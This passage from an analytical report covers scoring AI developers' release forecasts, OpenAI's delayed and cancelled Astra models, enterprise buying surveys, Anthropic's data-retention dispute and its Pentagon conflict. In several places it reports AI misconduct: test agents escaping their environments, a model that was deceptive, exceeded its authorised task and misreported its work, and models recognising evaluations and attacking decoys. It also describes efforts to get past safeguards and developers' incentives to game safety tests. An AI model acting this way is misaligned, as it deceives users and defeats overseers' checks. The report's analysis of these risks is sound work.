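|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Yes | 0.01 |
| 0.7 | No | 0.49 |
| 0.6 | Yes | 0.16 |
| Average | | 0.22 |

Someone who always forecast 0.5 would score 0.25, so this developer did only slightly better. If the second model had also launched on time, the score would have been 0.09.

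Developers almost never attach probabilities to their release dates. A scorer could treat every firm date as a 90% forecast. The nine forecasts above would then score 0.37 together, worse than giving every date a 50% chance. It would be better if developers gave the probabilities themselves.

The basic score is also the same whether a model is one day late or never appears. Forecasting several deadlines fixes this. Suppose a developer gives a 50% chance of release by the end of October, 80% by the end of November and 95% by the end of December, and the model arrives on 17 November. The squared errors are 0.25, 0.04 and 0.0025, which average about 0.10. If the model had not arrived by the end of the year, the average would have been about 0.60.

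Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they give an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts. Altman's four correct ones are weak evidence, because a person whose forecasts come true only 70% of the time would get four in a row right about 24% of the time. Measuring an 80% success rate with a standard error of 5 percentage points takes 64 forecasts, and a developer with three major releases a year would need about 21 years to make that many.

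Developers could build a record faster by forecasting more than release dates. Before each release, they could also predict the price, the model's scores on particular tests, or how often its safeguards will interrupt legitimate work. But several forecasts about one model are less informative than the same number of forecasts about different models, because one late problem with a model can make every forecast about it wrong.

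### Why OpenAI slowed Astra down

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra, its next major model, had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from only a general goal (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*). In the three weeks before this announcement, agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped from their test environments at least three times.

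OpenAI paused Astra work that didn't meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official saying OpenAI had told the administration it planned to delay the release. But OpenAI had not given customers a date. According to Webull, an investment platform, Altman said the company needed a little longer, "but hopefully not too long!", which is too vague to score as a forecast.

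On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a wider slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI said the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays" but gave no total. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work being monitored.

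OpenAI acted without waiting for its main rival, Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had insisted days earlier that its safeguards were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. So competition didn't prevent a short unilateral delay, even with both companies preparing to go public, though a delay of several months would be a harder test.

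OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the critical level but that its safeguards were now sufficient for release. The release began on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, reports that OpenAI at first limited access to businesses and said the model surpassed Anthropic's best. If it did, OpenAI still held the technical lead after the delay.

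OpenAI warned that the new safeguards, which protect the public from hacking, might slow or stop customers' legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT, a user might be able to review a paused action and continue, but a task running through a company's own software would stop.

### The October launch that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had called off the launch, and the company confirmed this to Reuters. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved in other ways but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorized task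 and reporting its work to users.

OpenAI does not appear to have promised the October date in public, so most customers would have learned of it only when the launch was called off. A track record limited to public promises would therefore show no missed deadline. It could perhaps list a kept safety promise, because OpenAI had said in August that it would require stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training. However, that promise was too vague for anyone to say exactly what would have broken it.

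OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so customers lost 17 to 47 days' use of an improved model, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 Astra would have launched. They could still use GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI did release two other models in the 6.1 series, Sol and Terra. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost.

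The cancellation also protected customers. A company that gives an AI agent access to its files would not want one that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. Customers might readily reward a developer for holding back such a model, but they have less reason to reward the August slowdown, which mainly protected potential victims of hacking.

No public sales figures isolate the effect of the cancellation. Anthropic released its own new model on 9 November, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers was in the news for much of October. OpenAI's newer models also cost less for the same work, which could reduce its revenue even if every customer stayed. Slower growth that autumn could have had any of these causes.

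### How a reward for punctuality can backfire

The Brier score encourages honesty only if the forecaster can't influence the outcome. If the true chance of a release is p, a forecast of f has an expected score of

(f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first part is the penalty for forecasting something other than p, and it disappears when the forecast is honest. The second part comes from real uncertainty, which a weather forecaster can't reduce. But a developer can reduce it to zero by deciding to release the model on the promised date regardless of the test results.

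Suppose OpenAI had publicly given GPT-6.1 Astra a 90% chance of release by the end of October. Cancelling the launch after the model failed its tests would have scored 0.81, while launching anyway would have scored 0.01, where lower is better. If customers gave OpenAI an extra $50 million of business for the better score, they would in effect be paying it to ignore the tests. The announcement might also have made cancelling harder, because a company looks worse when it abandons a public date than a private one.

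A developer could also improve its score by padding its dates. If it expects to finish in March, it can promise June and either release early or hold the finished model until the deadline. This is much less dangerous than rushing, and the developer might use some of the extra time for testing. But meeting a date it could hardly miss is little evidence of how well it understands its own work.

OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025), an entry in the organization's monitor of AI incidents and hazards, covers OpenAI's July 2025 delay. The stated reason for including it is that the model could plausibly lead to harm. A customer who simply counted entries would hold the delay against OpenAI, even though OpenAI had postponed the model to test it further.

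### Making the forecast depend on the tests

A developer could instead forecast what it will do if the model passes its safety tests. OpenAI already publishes results that would work as conditions. In one test, it placed decoy targets around very hard hacking tasks to see whether a model would attack the decoys instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to attack them in 56% of the simulations, while GPT-6 Astra never did. In another set of tests, with prompts designed to get around safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

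A conditional forecast based on these tests might read: "If the model attacks none of the decoys and refuses at least 90% of the forbidden requests by 25 September, there is a 90% chance that we will release it by 31 October." If the model fails, the scorer cancels the forecast, so the developer isn't penalized for waiting. If it passes and the developer is still late, the forecast counts as a miss.

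The same tests would need to recur from one model to the next, and some do. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for GPT-6.1 Terra, includes the decoy test and a section on avoiding deception. OpenAI could also apply a condition at an existing formal step. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), a model in the Astra class must undergo an alignment evaluation before employees can use it, and the evaluation can block that use.

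Conditional forecasts would tempt the developer to choose easy tests, to train the model on tasks so similar to the tests that a pass means little, or to keep submitting new versions until one passes. If an unsafe version has a 20% chance of passing by luck, and the developer submits five such versions with independent results, there is a 67% chance that at least one will pass. The developer should therefore publish the tests and pass marks in advance and report every attempt.

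A developer that is late for commercial reasons might want its model to fail its safety test, because a failure would cancel the release-date forecast. Scorers could discourage this by asking the developer to also forecast whether the model will pass. That would restore some of the pressure to pass an unsafe model, so customers probably shouldn't tie much money to this second forecast.

A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test could meet every condition in the forecast and still be unsafe for customers to use. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognizing when it was being evaluated.

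GPT-6.2 Astra also shows why the standard for release has to be public. In OpenAI's tests, its alignment was mostly similar to GPT-6 Astra's, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra seven weeks earlier partly because of a similar fault. The fault may have been much milder in the new model, or OpenAI may have judged the whole product differently. Jain's public explanation gave no scores for GPT-6.1 Astra, so customers can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the same standard or a lower one.

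### Reasons for delay and outside confirmation

A simpler remedy is to let the developer explain a missed date. In its August and September posts, OpenAI said which work it had stopped, why, and when some of it had resumed. That kind of explanation is much more useful to a customer than "technical reasons". It is also harder for the developer to give, because it means admitting to a problem.

But safety could be a flattering excuse for a model that is simply late or worse than a rival's. A company might even attract customers by calling its model too powerful to release yet. When a company cites safety for a delay, it should therefore name the failed test and the date of the result, so that an evaluator can check the explanation, privately if the details are too dangerous to publish.

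Governments sometimes influence when a model is released. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because the US government asked it to. In early August the administration was still working out how it would review new models, and Axios reported that companies didn't know how long a review would take. A developer should state whether its forecast includes review time. It shouldn't lose points for a delay that officials requested, if the officials confirm they requested it.

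SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, gave a detailed account of one outside check in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio got access to the model |
| 30 October | It reported its preliminary findings to OpenAI |
| 6 November | OpenAI supplied updated versions |
| 13 November | SecureBio delivered its final report |
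| 17 November | OpenAI released the model |
| 2 December | SecureBio published a summary and the full report |

SecureBio asked the model to help evade the checks that companies use to keep dangerous DNA from people who might misuse it. With OpenAI's separate biological filters turned off, an early version refused only 2.1% of the requests, although earlier models had refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused 100%. Versions with the full set of safeguards had always refused every request, so customers might never have encountered the weakness. It still mattered because attackers sometimes get past filters and OpenAI could turn them off for trusted users.

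A developer trying to meet a date could abuse this process too. It could give the evaluator access so late that there is no time to fix anything, or choose an evaluator that covers only the risks where the model does well. SecureBio examined biological misuse, so its report doesn't show that GPT-6.2 Astra describes its work honestly. SecureBio also had no stated power to delay the launch, and OpenAI released the model four days after receiving the final report.

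The version on sale may also differ from the one that outsiders tested. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*, reports that early testers found the models got stuck in loops or stopped before finishing a task. OpenAI thought some of them had missed last-minute improvements. Such changes may be harmless, but an outside confirmation should name the exact version it covers, and the developer should say what it has changed since.

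The best forecasts for a safety record may be about results from outside evaluators. Before SecureBio began testing, OpenAI could have predicted what share of requests the model would refuse with the filters off. A prediction of 95% would have been badly wrong, and customers would have learned that OpenAI had misjudged its own safeguards. This kind of forecast puts no pressure on the release date, but it only works if the developer can't influence the evaluator.

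### What an accurate date is worth to a business

A business can benefit from accurate release dates even if it has no interest in catastrophic risks. It has to set budgets, reserve staff to test the new model and decide whether to adapt its software to the current one. Suppose a company reserves ten engineers, at $4,000 a week each, to move its systems to a new model in October. If the launch slips and they have no other work, each week of delay costs the company $40,000. A company might also have paid to adapt its software to GPT-6 Astra in October without knowing that a far cheaper model would arrive in November.

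These customers need an accurate date more than an early one. If a developer says in September that its model will come out in mid-December, and it does, a business can plan around that. A reward for accuracy would therefore leave time for testing, as long as the developer could allow for it when setting the date. But customers who want the best model now would still go to a faster rival. An announced date also gives rivals useful information and may lead customers to postpone purchases, which helps explain why developers prefer to say "soon".

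Early warning of a delay is valuable too, and a scoring rule can reward it by averaging the forecast's score over time. Suppose a developer gives a 90% chance of an October release throughout August, lowers it to 10% for September after a bad test result, and then cancels. Its average score for those two months is about 0.41, where lower is better, instead of 0.81 if it had stayed at 90%. Admitting the problem early improves the developer's score and leaves it with less to gain from launching anyway.

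No public contract or tender appears to reward an AI developer for accurate release forecasts. Standard software contracts often protect vendors from being held to their forecasts. Under Salesforce's subscription agreement, for example, customers accept that their purchases don't depend on future features or on the company's public comments about them. Federal contractor ratings include a grade for schedule, but it covers the delivery dates in a particular contract, which usually doesn't include a developer's general release plans.

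The closest existing commitments concern the withdrawal of old models. Anthropic, for instance, promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. A buyer could ask for similar commitments for new models, such as a monthly release forecast and a credit of 1% of the annual fee ($20,000 on a $2 million contract) if the developer gives less than 30 days' warning of a delay. The credit should not apply when a named evaluator confirms that a late test failure caused the delay. Otherwise, a developer with thousands of such contracts would again have a reason to launch on time despite the failure.

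## What business customers say they want from AI suppliers and what they buy

Developers will offer contract terms like these only if customers ask for them. Many business customers say they want safe AI suppliers. In a 2024 survey, they named "security and safety" slightly more often than price or performance as a reason for changing models. Economists call such answers stated preferences and compare them with revealed preferences, which are what customers' purchases show. Customers can tell an interviewer that safety matters without giving anything up, but if they act on it they may have to pay more or wait longer.

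### The 2024 survey

For *2024: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2024), the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures surveyed 600 people who make technology decisions at US companies with at least 50 employees. As reasons for moving to a new language model, 46% cited security and safety, 44% price, 42% performance and 41% expanded capabilities.

These shares add up to 173%, so respondents could evidently give more than one reason, and the result doesn't show how many put safety first. Safety's small lead over price could also be due to chance, because with 600 respondents each figure has a sampling error of about 4 percentage points in either direction.

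"Security and safety" is a broad answer. A manager might choose it out of worry about leaked customer records or about biological weapons. The first worry is probably much more common. When Menlo asked about failed AI trials, respondents blamed data privacy for 21% of them and technical problems, especially false statements by the model, for 15%.

Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it had some reason to present safety as a selling point, but it attributed Anthropic's growth that year to the quality of its model. Anthropic's share of the business market doubled from 12% to 24% as some companies switched from OpenAI's GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Menlo considered the best model at the time.

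### Later surveys and their sponsors

In the summer of 2025, Menlo Ventures (2025) surveyed 150 technical decision-makers at large companies and well-funded startups and concluded that they changed models for performance rather than price. *Changing of the guard*, heise's German news report on the survey, gives the figures as 61% for performance, 36% for price and 22% for security and compliance.

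This doesn't mean concern about safety halved in nine months. The second survey had different respondents, and the answer mentioned "compliance" instead of "safety". Very few people may also have answered the question. Only 11% of respondents, about 17 people, had changed supplier in the past year. If Menlo asked only them, the 22% would be about four people.

*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports on Andreessen Horowitz's January 2026 survey of 100 senior executives at very large companies. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI. Executives who used Anthropic for software development and data analysis consistently said they had adopted it because its models had improved quickly.

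The technology news site VentureBeat runs monthly surveys. In its August survey, respondents most often named inflexibility as their main concern about letting a model developer control the software that coordinates a company's AI agents (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*).

| Survey | Respondents | Sponsor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo, autumn 2024 | 600 technology decision-makers in the US | Investor in Anthropic | Security and safety 46%, price 44%, performance 42% |
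| Menlo, summer 2025 | 150 technical decision-makers | Investor in Anthropic | Performance 61%, price 36%, security and compliance 22% |
| Andreessen Horowitz, January 2026 | 100 executives at companies with revenue of at least $500 million | Investor in OpenAI | Better models drove Anthropic's growth |
| VentureBeat, August 2026 | 169 people at organizations with at least 100 employees | News site | Main concern: inflexibility 28%, dependence on one supplier 16% |

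The two investors disagree about who leads the market, and each names the company it has invested in as the leader. Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) estimated from a third Menlo survey, of 495 US decision-makers, that Anthropic received 40% of business spending on language models and OpenAI 27%. Wang, Kahl and Xu put OpenAI's share at about 56%. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast* reports that the executives expected Anthropic to have about 18% in 2026.

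The gap could come from differences in which companies each firm covered, rather than dishonesty. Menlo's market estimates include startups, while Andreessen Horowitz surveyed only large companies and left out AI coding startups, which buy a lot from Anthropic. Both firms disclose their investments. As far as their descriptions show, neither chose its respondents at random, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for the whole market.

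### What customers mean by safety

The answers make more sense once the different worries are separated by who would suffer.

| Concern | Example | Who mainly suffers |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection | A supplier stores a law firm's confidential files and thieves steal them | The customer and its clients |
| Reliability | An AI agent damages a company's software | The customer |
| Legal exposure | A bank can't explain an AI system's decision to its regulator | The customer |
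| Catastrophic risk | A model helps a stranger make a biological weapon | The public |

Most of what customers call safety or trust belongs in the first three rows. The executives in the Andreessen Horowitz survey gave data security as one reason for preferring closed models, which customers use through the developer instead of downloading. They associated trust with accurate answers and with suppliers they already knew. Tully and colleagues expect demand for records of what AI agents have done, so that companies can explain their decisions. Catastrophic risk isn't listed separately among the main reasons in these surveys.

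Safety research could still help a developer sell to these customers. VentureBeat argued in an earlier article that Anthropic's safety work makes its models more predictable, which businesses value. Gunjan Patel of the security company Palo Alto Networks, which gave Claude to 2,500 developers, said Anthropic's staff "discuss security implications in every meeting". The software company GitLab praised Claude for avoiding "distracting, unsafe, or deceptive behaviors". A model that doesn't deceive its user is better for the customer and probably for everyone else, so the two kinds of safety overlap here.

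The article goes further and attributes Anthropic's lead over OpenAI to predictability. Its main evidence that customers value predictability is a social media post by Simon Smith, an executive at the marketing company Klick Health. Smith wrote that he kept returning to Claude for business documents because he preferred its writing, and found GPT-5.2 "more mechanical than its predecessor". In the passages quoted, he doesn't mention safety, and he thought OpenAI's best models were probably the smartest available. The market shares the article uses to show Anthropic's lead are estimates by Menlo, one of Anthropic's investors.

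### What companies buy

Stated preferences have already been a poor guide to what businesses use in this market. When a16z (2024) surveyed business leaders about their plans for 2024, 46% said they preferred or strongly preferred open-source models. In Menlo's surveys, open-source models made up 19% of business use in 2024 and 11% at the end of 2025. The two firms surveyed different people, but a preference that strong should have led to more use than Menlo found.

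Records of payments and sign-ins don't depend on what customers say, but each covers only part of the market. Ramp handles company cards and bills, Okta manages employees' sign-ins at more than 20,000 organizations, and OpenRouter passes software developers' requests to the models they choose.

| Source | What it measures | Result | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okta, March 2026 | Companies with accounts | Anthropic overtook OpenAI | Models bought through cloud providers |
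| Ramp, April 2026 | Businesses that paid each developer | Anthropic 34.4%, OpenAI 32.3% | Large companies that use other payment services |
| Ramp, August 2026 | The same | Anthropic 43.8%, OpenAI 39.8% | The same |
| VentureBeat, August 2026 | Main platform for coordinating AI agents | OpenAI 33%, Google 24%, Anthropic 11% | Small companies; respondents chose to take part |
| OpenRouter, week of 7 September 2026 | Spending | OpenAI overtook Anthropic | Large companies with their own contracts |

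Ramp's April figures come from Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026), and Marshall reports Ramp's August figures and OpenRouter's. The leader depends on what the source counts. A company that pays Anthropic $20 a month adds as much to Ramp's percentage as one that pays $20 million a year. In VentureBeat's survey, 45 companies used Anthropic's agent platform but only 17 of them made it their main one, while 52 of the 75 companies that used OpenAI's did so. The leader in that survey has also changed almost every time, partly because the respondents have changed.

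Customers clearly did not leave Anthropic in large numbers after it withdrew its promise to pause. It withdrew the promise in February, then overtook OpenAI in Okta's data in March and in Ramp's in April. This is only a rough check on whether customers punished Anthropic, because it might have grown even faster if it had kept the promise.

Customers rarely change supplier. In Menlo's summer 2025 survey, 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier, 23% had not changed models and 11% had changed supplier. A developer that delays a release for a few weeks of testing will therefore keep most of its customers, but so will one that breaks a promise.

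But a customer can punish a supplier without leaving, by giving it less work. In the Andreessen Horowitz survey, 81% of companies used or were testing at least three model families, and Okta found that most of its customers used more than one AI platform. A company that cut Anthropic's share of its work from 70% to 40% would still count as a customer in Okta's and Ramp's figures. The 11% could therefore understate the lost profit in the reputation condition, m, which could also be hard for outsiders to see.

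The person who chooses the model may also never see a safety record. Tully and colleagues estimate that 27% of spending on AI applications starts with individual users, compared with 7% for traditional software. An engineer who signs up with a company card will probably compare models by trying them.

Price seems to matter a lot to some customers. Fortune (2026) reports that in mid-July, US companies on OpenRouter sent a record 58% of their tokens (the units of text that models process) to Chinese models, because those models offered more for the money. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the most popular Chinese developers there, received a D- or an F in July's AI Safety Index. Counting tokens exaggerates the shift in spending. If the Chinese models cost a tenth as much per token, 58% of the tokens would account for only about 12% of spending. Large companies were also much more cautious, at least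 in 2025, when Menlo put Chinese open models at 1% of their use.

### Why Anthropic's growth is not evidence of a safety reward

Anthropic has a reputation for caution, but its rapid growth doesn't show that customers are paying for that caution, because several other things changed at the same time. Claude became the leading model for writing software just as businesses started to spend heavily on AI coding. That spending grew from $550 million to $4 billion in 2025. Tully and colleagues attribute Anthropic's rise to this market, where they estimate its share at 54% and OpenAI's at 21%.

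Coding could account for the whole of Anthropic's lead in Menlo's figures. If coding made up half of business spending on language models, Anthropic's 40% share overall and 54% share in coding would leave it with 26% of everything else. The same calculation gives OpenAI 33%, so OpenAI would lead outside coding. If customers were mainly rewarding caution, Anthropic ought to do well in other sensitive work too.

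Spending also depends on price. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reports that Anthropic has been strict about discounts for customers who use up what they bought, which gave OpenAI a chance to be more flexible. In spending data, a customer who moved to OpenAI for a discount would look the same as one who had lost trust in Anthropic.

To separate these explanations, a marketplace like OpenRouter could randomly divide its business customers into three groups. The first would see only each model's price and test scores. The second would also see whether the developer had kept its promises on data protection and reliability, while the third would instead see whether it had kept its promises on weapons tests and security against theft. Because the randomly assigned groups would face the same models, coding tools and prices, any difference in their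 purchases would come from the record they were shown.

The experiment would need far more customers than the surveys had. If 40% of the first group chose the more careful developer, the marketplace would need about 1,500 customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rate of 45% in another group. Detecting a rate of 42% with the same probability would take about 9,500 customers in each group.

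If the marketplace also varied discounts and release dates, it could measure how much delay a good safety record offsets. For example, if a good record attracted as many customers as a 6% discount, and each month of delay lost as many as a 3% price rise, the record would offset a two-month delay for extra testing. Very large companies negotiate their own contracts, so they would have to choose between hypothetical offers instead, which has some of the weakness of a survey.

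### Fable 5 and the 30-day rule

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with two safety measures that mainly protect the public but inconvenience customers. The first sends some requests to a weaker model, which affects less than 5% of sessions on average, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model*. A security company would probably notice the safeguards more often than an advertising agency.

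The second measure started a dispute that lasted all summer. Some businesses had zero-data-retention contracts, under which Anthropic did not store their prompts or the model's answers. For Fable 5 and its more restricted version, Mythos 5, Anthropic required even these customers to let it store both for 30 days.

There is a good safety reason for this. An attacker can keep rewording a forbidden request until one version gets past the safeguards. If each version has a 0.5% chance of working, at least one of 300 attempts will succeed about 78% of the time. A single attempt may look harmless, but the pattern is obvious to anyone who can see all 300. Anthropic said it would not train models on the data, would log every time a reviewer opened it, and would delete the data after 30 days unless its systems had flagged the content or the law required keeping it.

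*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The day after the launch, Microsoft, which resells the model, told its employees not to use it for work, according to Mentat's *Zero, with an asterisk* (2026). The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI reasoning, would not run its verified tests because Anthropic would have stored its secret questions. The research firm Forrester says in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) that it prepared advice for its clients on how to discuss the release with their boards.

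*While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) contains the most dramatic account. An adviser told Forlini that companies had an "almost allergic reaction" and that "the industry at large totally rejected it". The adviser, who spoke anonymously because his company works closely with Anthropic, was well placed to hear complaints, but he did not say how many customers left. According to Ramp's figures, more businesses were paying Anthropic in August than in April. Some companies probably refused Fable 5 and kept using Anthropic's other models.

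In July, the chief executives of Microsoft and Palantir warned companies that relying on frontier developers could expose their business secrets. Both companies sell their own AI software, so they stood to gain from the warning. OpenAI and Anthropic say they don't train on business customers' data.

### How Anthropic responded

According to DeepLearning.AI's article, Anthropic predicted in its August risk report that customers used to zero retention would dislike the rule, and warned that sales could suffer unless rivals adopted it too. On 19 August, OpenAI instead reaffirmed in a post that approved business customers could use its best models with zero retention.

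The next day, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic would soften its rule. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that by 2 September the company was backing away from the rule for business customers as it launched the next versions of the models. It planned to have customers store the data themselves for the same 30 days, on their own servers or with a cloud provider, while Anthropic's software scanned it for signs of attack. Until that system was ready, eligible companies could use Fable with no data retention.

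In the short term, competition weakened a safeguard, much as the racing models predict. For those companies, Anthropic temporarily lost a way to spot attacks spread over many requests. In the longer term, the pressure might produce a better system for both sides. OpenAI has announced a similar system. But neither company has explained how its software would read data that its staff supposedly can't see, so outsiders can't yet tell whether the new systems will catch as many attacks.

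Strict rules can also drive customers to models that nobody monitors. Forlini reports that more companies are considering open models that they can run on their own equipment. Running the models themselves gives companies full control of their data, but usually means weaker performance and more work. It also leaves the original developer with no way to notice misuse.

The dispute is the clearest evidence so far that business customers will act on a developer's conduct. They noticed the change within a day, and some refused the product. But they were defending a promise that protected them, after Anthropic had made an exception to terms it had already agreed with them. A customer could reasonably be angry about that without having a view on whether the safeguard was a good idea. This suggests that customers will need no encouragement to hold a developer to the commitments in its safety record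 that cover their own data, but may object to some of those that protect the public.

### What the dispute cost

Mowshowitz gives Fable's data rules as one reason for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026, when its revenue rose 45% to $16.8 billion. He traces the issue to page 49 of the company's share prospectus. But he gives more weight to the models, since customers had disliked several versions of Claude Opus and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra, which came out in September despite a delay. Fable 5 was also off the market for a time, so even customers who had no objection to the data rules couldn't buy it. CX Today's *Fable 5's Double Exposure* explains that Anthropic withdrew it after the US government restricted access by foreign nationals.

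Anthropic could estimate the cost of the change from its own sales records by comparing the customers it affected with the rest. According to a later version of its help page, the change applied only to organizations with zero retention. Other customers had the same models and prices and experienced the same withdrawal, but their data terms stayed the same. The next table illustrates the comparison with invented numbers.

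| Customers | Spending in the three months before the launch | Spending in the three months after | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| With zero-retention contracts | $1 billion | $1.15 billion | 15% |
| Without them | $1 billion | $1.45 billion | 45% |

The difference of 30 percentage points, or $300 million over the three months, would be an estimate of the rule's effect. The estimate would be convincing only if the two groups had grown at similar rates before June. Customers with zero retention are more likely to be banks and hospitals, which may have been slower to adopt a new model for other reasons.

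### Safety in Anthropic's share prospectus

Safety is part of what Anthropic offers investors. The company states on the first page of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October 2026, that it is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of others affected by its conduct and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. It describes this structure as consistent with its commitment to safety. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, quotes a letter in which the founders call Anthropic "a deeply values-driven organization".

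Safety also appears throughout the 93 pages of risks. Anthropic warns that its models could develop too fast for it to put adequate safeguards in place, which could lead to accidents, regulation and damage to its reputation. But its precautions and restrictions, such as the data rule, can also lose it business. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company's dispute with the Pentagon could likewise lead customers to delay or cancel purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

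A careful developer can be hurt by a rival's mistakes too. Anthropic warns investors about a serious accident involving any company's frontier model, even if Anthropic's own models do no harm. Suppose each of five developers has a 1% chance of causing an accident that would drive customers away from all five. If one developer halves its own risk, the total risk falls only from about 5% to about 4.5%. That developer pays for all of its precautions, but most of the risk to its sales still comes from the other four.

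These warnings are little help in judging how much money is at stake, because companies list every risk they can think of, partly so that shareholders can't later sue them for hiding one. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic plays down in the prospectus how much it would sacrifice for safety. He also reports that Anthropic tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to speed up its own research, which is a strong claim about the commercial value of speed.

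### Does trust win contracts?

Lightspeed, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, thinks AI companies don't have to choose between safety and speed. It argues in *AI Safety vs AI Scalability is a False Dichotomy* (2025) that large companies pay much more for AI they can trust: "Capabilities get you in the room. Reliability will get you the contract." It cites Rubrik, a data backup company it had also invested in, which built security into its product before ransomware became a common worry. Customers then paid extra for protection that rivals couldn't quickly copy.

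Rubrik's customers are a good example of companies paying for their own safety. A company that loses its data suffers the damage itself, so it needs little persuading to pay for protection. This doesn't show that the same company would pay to protect strangers.

Lightspeed's main evidence about AI is that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, reached $500 million in annualized revenue within three months. It attributes this to businesses trusting the tool not to damage their software. Businesses may well trust it, but they could also have bought it because it writes better code, and the revenue figure fits both explanations equally well.

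Lightspeed also predicted that companies which race ahead without safety "will hit a ceiling". The popularity of Chinese models on OpenRouter is some evidence against this, at least among smaller customers who care about price. Another test came on 30 July 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organizations' systems. Its share of the businesses on Ramp still grew slightly faster than OpenAI's in August. But OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident nine days earlier, so customers who wanted to punish one company had little reason to prefer the other.

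The argument is more convincing as a description of an entry requirement. A hospital or a bank may refuse any supplier that fails its checks on security and data handling, however good the model is. In the Andreessen Horowitz survey, about 80% of companies were comfortable using models hosted by the developers themselves, up from about 40% in March 2024, so the leading developers seem to be passing such checks more often. But once three developers have all passed, the customer can choose among them on quality and price, so exceeding the standard adds very little to the large gain from meeting it. Weapons tests are unlikely to be part of that standard unless a regulator or a very large buyer requires them.

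Lightspeed's other example was a US government contract worth up to $200 million, which it said Anthropic could not have won without its guarantees of reliability. Four months later, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, because the company would not drop its limits on how they could use it.

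## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's terms barred the government from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded that the company drop both limits. Anthropic refused in the same month that it withdrew its promise to pause. The government then tried to cut the company off from all federal business.

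### From a contract to a ban

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the limits had not seemed to worry them. The Pentagon even gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
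| July 2025 | The Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million |
| Autumn 2025 | The Pentagon asked for the right to "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its limits but kept two |
| 24 February 2026 | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept |
| 26 February | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused |
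| 27 February | President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with the company |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk |
| 9 March | Anthropic sued in California and in Washington, DC |
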